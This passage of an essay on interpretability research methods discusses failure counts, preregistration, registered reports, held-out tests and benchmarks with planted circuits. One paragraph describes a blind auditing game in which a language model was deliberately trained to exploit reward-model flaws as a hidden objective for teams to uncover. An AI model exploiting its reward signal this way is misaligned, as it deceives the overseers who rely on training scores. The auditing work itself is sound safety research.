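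Part of their argument is theoretical. A modern model's weights can take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, it should have been possible to build a far smaller model, so any explanation that short must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This argument is strong against summaries of a whole model but weaker against a circuit paper that explains one narrow behaviour. Even a narrow explanation can miss exceptions, though, as GPT-2 small's odd failures with "Lisa" and "the keys" show.

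The argument also rests on the track record of five lines of research that first looked promising: feature visualisation, saliency maps, the apparent meanings of neurons in BERT, a study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and SAEs. In the Chinchilla study, researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, but those components worked less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

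Hendrycks and Hiscott's list is also selective. It contains only disappointments, just as Potts's reply to sceptics names successes, and neither gives the number of attempts. They don't mention Anthropic's statement that its graphs fail on most prompts, although it would have given them a number. Their opening also overstates DeepMind's decision by saying the company was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability. Smith and colleagues had deprioritised only fundamental research on SAEs and planned other work on the insides of models. Hendrycks and Hiscott later correctly refer to SAEs alone.

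Much of their evidence also comes from interpretability researchers. DeepMind's own teams reported both the limits of the Chinchilla result and the weakness of SAEs. These reports count against the claim that the field hides its failures, though there could still be many more that nobody has reported.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would start instead from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Hendrycks has worked on this approach, so he has a stake in the comparison. One reader replies that it also rests on questionable assumptions, such as that a concept always corresponds to a fixed direction in the model's activations. In his talk, Nanda agrees in part with Hendrycks and Hiscott. He thinks complete reverse engineering has been unproductive, and his favourite example of useful work relies on a simple pattern across the whole network. But he still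 finds SAEs valuable for generating ideas, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of almost no returns.

Another reader, who signs as John, replies that his team examined 15 features in a Llama model trained further on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, and that 13 of them barely affected its predictions when removed, although they looked meaningful. He also reports that groups of features that were active together had larger effects, with three of five groups exceeding the best single feature by two to seven times. Nobody seems to have checked these figures, and together the two results suit his argument that features make more sense in groups. Even so, readers learn more from his failure count than they would from two attractive examples.

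### What the counts from 2026 measure

Two of the 2026 experiments counted other kinds of failure. Korznikov and colleagues counted the planted features that SAEs missed, and Mahale counted the combinations of settings that produced no circuit.

Estimating how often language models have legible mechanisms requires knowing how many different behaviours a team tried to explain and how many it gave up on. None of the 2026 studies discussed here reports these numbers for a varied set of behaviours in a language model. Anthropic's rough figure from 2025 is still the closest.

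### A template for reporting failures

The simplest remedy is for teams to include such a count in every paper. Tu, Brunner and Lang, who edit a computational-linguistics journal, argue more generally for documenting failures. They say that researchers usually discard failed experiments, and that a record of them helps others improve their methods. The record also shows progress if someone later repeats the experiment and succeeds.

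For circuit research, the record could fit in a short table. The entries here are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Source of the behaviours | A public list of 500 short grammar and fact-recall tasks |
| Selection rule | 40 tasks drawn at random |
| Meaning of "attempted" | Someone ran at least one patching experiment |
| Meaning of "explained" | On new prompts, a circuit of at most 200 edges has a faithfulness of at least 85% and beats 100 random circuits of its size, and separate tests support the role of each part |
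| Attempted | 40 |
| Explained | 9 |
| Partly explained | 13, where the circuit scored well but the tests did not support the roles |
| Abandoned | 18: no circuit met the threshold (10), two weeks ran out (5), the software failed (3) |

The team explained 9 of 40 behaviours, a failure rate of 77.5%. With a sample this small, the failure rate across all 500 tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 88%. Ten searches ran to the end and found nothing, which is some evidence that those behaviours have no compact circuit, but the three tasks abandoned because of software crashes provide no such evidence.

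One objection is that "attempted" and "explained" are hard to define, and the success rate in the invented example depends heavily on the definitions. If partly explained behaviours count as successes, the rate rises to 55%. If the team excludes the eight tasks it dropped for lack of time or because of software faults, the rate is 28%. If the team had also looked briefly at another 60 tasks and rejected them before running an experiment, the rate could arguably be 9%.

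This is a good reason not to publish a single percentage, but a table with the counts and definitions lets readers calculate whichever rate they need. Even imperfect definitions would be an improvement. The estimate "about a quarter of the prompts we tried" gives no definitions, and it is still one of the most informative published statements about attribution graphs.

A more serious problem is that a team can raise its success rate by choosing easier tasks. If readers treat that rate as a mark of quality, researchers will have a new reason to avoid behaviours that look messy. Readers could detect some of this from the selection rule in the table. Success rates would be comparable between teams only if the teams drew their tasks from the same list, ideally one that none of them had written.

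The time needed looks manageable, at least for prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that when their method works, they can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, although follow-up experiments take longer. At that speed, one researcher could make a first pass through 100 randomly chosen prompts in 100 to 200 hours, or roughly three to five working weeks. Prompts that are hard to explain might take longer, so the team would need to set a time limit for each prompt and report how often they reached it.

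## Preregistration and targets fixed in advance

A team that fills in such a table at the end of a project can still choose definitions of "attempted" and "explained" that suit its results. Preregistration makes that harder because researchers post a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, methods and success criteria before running the decisive experiments. They then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures, so readers can tell which tests were planned and which were added later.

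Medical researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s to help recruit participants. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces modern preregistration to parapsychology, where the journal editor Martin Johnson introduced it in 1974 to make experiments more rigorous.

A team can preregister a study, find nothing and never publish it. Registered reports address this by having reviewers judge the question and methods before any results exist, so reviewers can't favour clean results at that stage. The journal then commits to publishing the finished paper whatever the results, provided the authors keep to the plan. *Registered Reports*, an early editorial on the format, presents it as a partial solution to psychologists' lack of incentives to run replications or report negative results.

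### Positive results in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% success rate is suspicious even without the comparison. If every hypothesis in the standard papers were true and every study had a 95% chance of detecting a true effect, about 95% would have succeeded. Psychologists can't be right about every hypothesis, and many of their studies are too small to have a 95% chance of detecting a true effect. Part of the excess arises because Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive.

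The 52-point gap may partly reflect which studies become registered reports, so it does not measure the effect of the format itself. Authors choose the format, and researchers who doubt a hypothesis, or want to retest someone else's, have the most to gain from a promise of publication, so registered reports may test hypotheses that are less likely to be true. The two groups of papers also came from different journals and covered different topics. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both are a plausible factor in the gap.

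In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two standard papers from the same journal and period, as similar as possible in topic, design and population. She then coded every hypothesis she could identify. On average, the results at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in a standard paper.

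The odds calculation used earlier for clean and messy results shows how much the matching matters. Suppose registered reports show the true mix of results and selective publication explains the whole gap. A positive result would then have to be about 30 times as likely to appear as a negative one on Scheel and colleagues' figures, and about four times as likely on O'Mahony's averages. Even the lower figure could be too high, because matching papers by topic doesn't remove the difference between researchers who choose registered reports and those who don't.

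Preregistration without a promise to publish seems to do less. When other psychologists compared 193 preregistered studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar unregistered ones, 69% of the preregistered results were positive, compared with 68% of the unregistered results. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116. The three comparisons counted hypotheses differently, so their percentages aren't exactly comparable. But they suggest that the promise to publish matters more than the plan, and interpretability researchers who have preregistered so far, such as Mahale, did so without that promise.

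O'Mahony also found that papers with more supported hypotheses were cited more, among both registered reports and standard papers. Even if a journal publishes a null result because it promised to publish the study whatever the outcome, other researchers may still pay less attention to it.

### The workshops at NeurIPS

Machine-learning researchers have tried something close to registered reports. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, organisers ran preregistration workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. The organisers argue in *The pre-registration experiment* that the field typically rewards only positive results, so researchers leave out negative ones and other groups waste time repeating the same experiments.

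Authors submitting to the NeurIPS pre-registration workshop first sent a paper with a protocol and no results. Reviewers had to assess the argument and the experimental design instead of comparing numbers (NeurIPS, *The pre-registration workshop*). The authors then ran the experiments and could submit a second paper with the results. In the 2021 call (NeurIPS, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*), the organisers said the second review would check for a "good-faith attempt" at the promised experiments, and a failed hypothesis was no reason to reject the paper.

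The first workshop produced a volume of proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, with papers on topics such as choosing which examples to label first, but it did not start a trend. Søgaard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the 2019 and 2021 workshops had seemingly not yet led to publications or a change in practice, although according to the 2021 website, papers were on the way.

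The experiment is hard to judge because the organisers don't seem to have published how many accepted proposals their authors completed, or how many hypotheses the results supported. They also don't seem to have explained why they stopped after 2021. This is a guess, but time may have been a problem, because authors had to pass one review, run the experiments and pass another, while competitors could post finished results within weeks.

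### Two sides of the debate in language processing

Søgaard and colleagues wrote their discussion as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Zeny defends a 2021 proposal by van Miltenburg and colleagues to bring preregistration to NLP, and Socart attacks it. Zeny says preregistration would separate tests of a hypothesis from explorations, discourage researchers from hunting for a dataset on which their idea works, and give null results a fair chance. Zeny adds that reviewers could catch a bad design before anyone spends money on it.

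Socart replies that reviewers may not be to blame for the shortage of null results. A researcher can show that a technique helps with a task by finding one setting where it works, but to show that it doesn't help, she would have to try every implementation, model and dataset. Perhaps reviewers are right to demand more evidence for a negative claim. Zeny concedes that preregistration wouldn't make such claims any easier to establish.

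The same imbalance affects circuits, since no number of failed searches proves that a behaviour has no compact mechanism. A team can still make a narrower claim, such as that a particular search found no circuit with at most 200 edges and at least 85% faithfulness. This claim is more informative if the team set those limits before searching.

Socart also worries that preregistration could make researchers less honest, because people who have publicly backed an idea may work harder to rescue it. He imagines two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect a certain technique to beat its rivals. Ann finds that a rival is better and writes this up as if she had predicted it. Bob keeps adding datasets until his favourite wins. Socart thinks Ann has served science better, and that a system which punishes her may lead more researchers to act like Bob. Zeny's answer is to let Ann relabel her study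 as exploratory, which would remove her reason to pretend she had predicted the result.

A third worry is that researchers will register ideas to claim them. If Bob registers first and Ann drops her plans, nobody independently checks Bob's work. That would be a problem for circuit research, where few people repeat anyone else's work as it is.

Søgaard and colleagues favour requiring preregistration only for confirmatory studies in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, such as medical or legal applications. They think most NLP research can tolerate errors because others quickly correct them. That argument is less convincing for interpretability, where the dispute over group operations, for example, took 20 months to sort out. And if a company cites a circuit as evidence that its model is safe, a mistake about the circuit could have consequences serious enough to fall under their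 rule.

### A template for experiments with AI agents

Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adapts preregistration to studies that use language models as experimental subjects, for example by having them play economic games. These studies examine behaviour rather than internal mechanisms, but as in circuit research, each run costs little and the researcher can choose among many defensible settings.

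Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed anchoring and present them as a robustness check. Readers could not know about the combinations that showed no effect or the opposite effect.

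The template therefore has researchers record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the main outcome and the rules for discarding responses. If they plan to test three models, they must name and report all three. They can also register a plan in stages, for instance by committing to use harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%.

The most useful entry for circuit researchers is the pilot history, where authors must say how many prompts they tried, which models they tested during development and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying 15 versions of a prompt isn't necessarily wrong, but readers should know that the registered version may be the one that gave the expected pattern.

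Vaccaro argues that sharing code cannot replace preregistration, because shared code lets others repeat the published analysis but leaves hidden the analyses that the researcher tried and dropped.

Vaccaro wants conferences to require authors to disclose whether they preregistered and, if they didn't, to justify not doing so. Small rewards might also help. Bell and Kampman cite a psychology journal where the share of papers with public data rose from 3% to 39% after the journal began awarding badges for good practice.

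### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, offers a procedure designed for interpretability. It has three stages:

1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register the test for it before generating the test data, and apply it blind to networks nobody has examined.
2. **Intervene.** Change the part of the network that supposedly matters, with controls, and check whether larger changes have larger effects.
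3. **Validate.** Test whether the claim itself holds in a new setting, with every adjustable setting frozen.

Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. The claim was about dimensions of that memory that don't vary with the input. On 300 fresh networks, the blind predictions scored 0.97 on the measure used for the harmful-request detectors, where 1 is perfect. At the cut-off Bugaud had registered, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and the predictions identified 92.0% of the true cases. Altering the supposed mechanism broke it in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

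Thirteen of Bugaud's 15 candidate hypotheses failed the registered thresholds. Few interpretability papers report such a count, which readers need to judge how easily a hypothesis could have passed by chance. Here, the later interventions make chance an unlikely explanation.

The procedure requires training many new networks, which is practical for small recurrent networks, but nobody will train 300 copies of a commercial language model to check a circuit. Bugaud's results also don't show how often hypotheses about language models would pass such tests, because a mechanism in a simple network may be far easier to state and test.

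### Targets that someone else has set

Researchers can also have someone else set the right answer and keep it hidden from them, so that they can't adjust the target.

InterpBench, released in 2024, is a collection of small transformers with planted circuits. Each was trained so that chosen parts carry out chosen steps of a known algorithm and the other parts have no effect on the output. A method for finding circuits can then be scored on how well its answer matches the planted circuit. MIB, the benchmark behind the BlackboxNLP competition, includes one of these networks, but most of its tests use ordinary language models. Nobody knows the true circuits in those models, so MIB can fix only the scoring rule in advance, and it uses measures related to faithfulness.

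In 2025 Anthropic set a harder target in a blind auditing game. One group trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the reward models that companies use to score a chatbot's answers during training. Four other teams had three days to find out what was odd about the model. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data succeeded, and SAEs were among their tools. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find the answer.

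Everyone knew from the start that there would be four results, so a team's failure couldn't be left out unnoticed. But four teams is a small sample, and because the successful ones had the training data as well as the weights, the game can't show how much interpretability contributed to their success.

Tests with planted targets also exclude the possibility that there is nothing tidy to find. The organisers know that the circuit or objective exists, so a failure to find it reflects on the method or the team. In an ordinary language model, a failed search may also mean that the behaviour has no compact mechanism. Organisers could make the tests more realistic by including some models with nothing planted and counting how often teams report a discovery anyway. They would still need other studies to learn how often natural networks are interpretable, and preregistration is the better tool for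 those studies.

### A worked example

The researcher who attributes a model's choice of "are" over "is" to 12 attention heads could register her study like this. The entries are invented.

| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Model | One exact version of the 144-head model |
| Behaviour | Preferring "are" to "is" after prompts like "The keys to the cabinet" |
| Work already done | Four behaviours tried and three dropped; two metrics and three kinds of replacement activation compared on 400 prompts |
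| Claim | 12 listed heads produce the behaviour: 4 find the plural noun and 8 carry that information forward |
| Test prompts | 500, which a colleague will write after registration using 100 new nouns |
| Replacement activations | Each head's average output over an equal mix of singular and plural prompts |
| Faithfulness | The circuit keeps at least 75% of the logit difference, after subtracting what is left with all 144 heads replaced |
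| Single prompts | The circuit prefers "are" on at least 90% of them |
| Completeness | Removing the 12 heads from the full model cuts the logit difference, above the same floor, by at least half |
| Roles | Giving the 4 noun heads their outputs from the singular version makes the circuit prefer "is" on at least 80% of prompts |
| Random circuits | The 12 heads beat at least 990 of 1,000 random sets of 12 |
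| Random networks | A classifier reads the noun's number more accurately from the 4 noun heads than from the same heads in each of 20 copies with randomised weights |
| If a test fails | The researcher posts all results within two months and names the failed test in the abstract |

Suppose the full model's average logit difference on the new prompts is 3.8, the circuit's is 3.1, and replacing all the heads leaves 0.9. The circuit accounts for 2.2 of a possible 2.9, or 76%, which just passes. The circuit fails only the completeness test. Removing its 12 heads from the full model lowers the difference only from 3.8 to 2.9, which is 31% of the possible drop, so other heads can produce much of the difference without them.

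Because of the registration, she can't publish the 76% and leave out the last experiment. She has to write that these heads are enough to produce the behaviour but that the model has other ways of producing it, which is still a clear finding. If the circuit had failed on faithfulness instead, she would have had to report that her account didn't extend beyond the nouns she started with.

The plan also makes it harder for her to argue about the threshold. A result of 74% would count as a failure, even though it hardly differs from 76%. Readers can judge a near miss for themselves, as long as she reports the number and keeps the original threshold.

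A researcher might also want to claim that other models work the same way. She can't preregister a list of heads for that test, because a copy of the model trained from a different random starting point may use heads in other positions. She would have to register a rule instead, such as that the same search with the same settings will find at most 12 heads that pass the faithfulness test. If all five of five new copies fit the rule, the true share of copies that fit it could still plausibly be as low as 48%. Twenty out of 20 would raise that lower limit to 83%, but she would have to train 20 networks.

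*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) argues that a pilot can predict how much testing it takes to certify a claim about mechanism, and can do so well enough for researchers to register the claim and the amount of testing in advance, as they do for clinical trials. A reviewer could then see before the experiment starts that five networks are too few.

### Most of the work is exploratory

The usual objection to preregistration is that interpretability researchers rarely begin with a hypothesis. They look around inside a model, notice something odd and investigate it. Socart's example is a 2019 study in which Pires and colleagues explored how a multilingual version of BERT transfers knowledge between languages. They found that transfer worked even between languages with different scripts, and worked best between languages with similar structures. Socart asks how they could have known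 in advance which comparisons would matter.

He is right about most of a project, but a circuit paper usually ends with a specific claim about which parts perform which roles. By then the exploration is over, and the researcher can register a test of the claim without having planned the work that led to it. In the worked example, this adds a set of prompts and perhaps a few days of work. Vaccaro accepts preliminary experiments, as do Bell and Kampman, provided that researchers keep them separate from the final test. Researchers who only want to show an interesting pattern, as Olah and Jermyn recommend for a young science, could skip registration and say that their work is exploratory.

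The label could count against them. If registered studies become easier to publish, supervisors may steer students towards behaviours with predictable answers. Socart expects this in NLP, and in circuit research it would strengthen the existing preference for easy tasks.

An advance prediction is also weak evidence for an explanation if a rival explanation makes the same prediction. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's matrix algorithm for group operations correctly predicted much of what they measured, and so did the account that later challenged it. If they had preregistered those measurements, the record would have shown a success. In a registered report, an outside reviewer can ask which other mechanisms would pass the planned tests while there is still time to add a test that distinguishes them. Researchers who only post a plan themselves do not get this review.

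### Running the experiment before registering it

Patching experiments can take minutes, so a researcher could run the whole study, keep what worked and then register it as a prediction. Vaccaro quotes a similar argument from economists, who doubt that preregistration helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. The template's pilot history and its signed statement that data collection hasn't begun would discourage cheating, but a dishonest author could lie in both.

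Held-out data offers better protection because it relies less on researchers' honesty. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes registering once before training a model, to fix the question and the measure of success, and again before opening the test data. The first registration matters because researchers can still choose a flattering question when they hold back data. In one social media example, a model could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, mainly because so few posts do. When predicting the number of re-posts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation.

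Testing again on new prompts would cut the 63% chance of a false pass in the earlier example of 1,000 wrong circuits. A circuit that passed by luck has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing again, so the chance of ending up with a false claim after both tests is about 0.06%.

This only works if the researcher can't see the new prompts in advance. A colleague could write them, as in the worked example, or a program could generate them using a public lottery number drawn after registration. The researcher can still practise on similar prompts of her own. If her circuit works on thousands of those, the practice has done no harm, because she has good evidence that the claim is true for prompts of that kind.

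It is harder to try out an analysis in advance on new networks than on new prompts, particularly if someone else trains the networks. New networks also test a broader claim, because a circuit that reappears in separately trained copies is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The largest models have no such copies, so researchers will usually have to use new prompts.

Held-out tests don't correct a lenient measure. If SAE features from a random network get good interpretability scores on old text, they will get good scores on new text too. The worked example therefore also includes random networks and a completeness test.

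Preregistration and targets fixed in advance also don't reveal which hypotheses a researcher dropped before registering. Socart imagines the Greek physician Hippocrates examining ten wounded soldiers, with the hypotheses that the heart is the seat of compassion and the brain the seat of reason. After a first look, he registers only the hypothesis about the brain. It could pass an honest test on soldiers he has never seen, and readers would not learn that he had dropped the hypothesis about the heart.

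The entry for work already done would reveal the dropped hypothesis if he filled it in truthfully. Registering both hypotheses before he examined anyone would be safer. A circuit team could do the same by posting its list of 40 randomly drawn behaviours before the first patching experiment and reporting on all 40. The team wouldn't have to predict any mechanisms at that stage, so even a purely exploratory project could post such a list.
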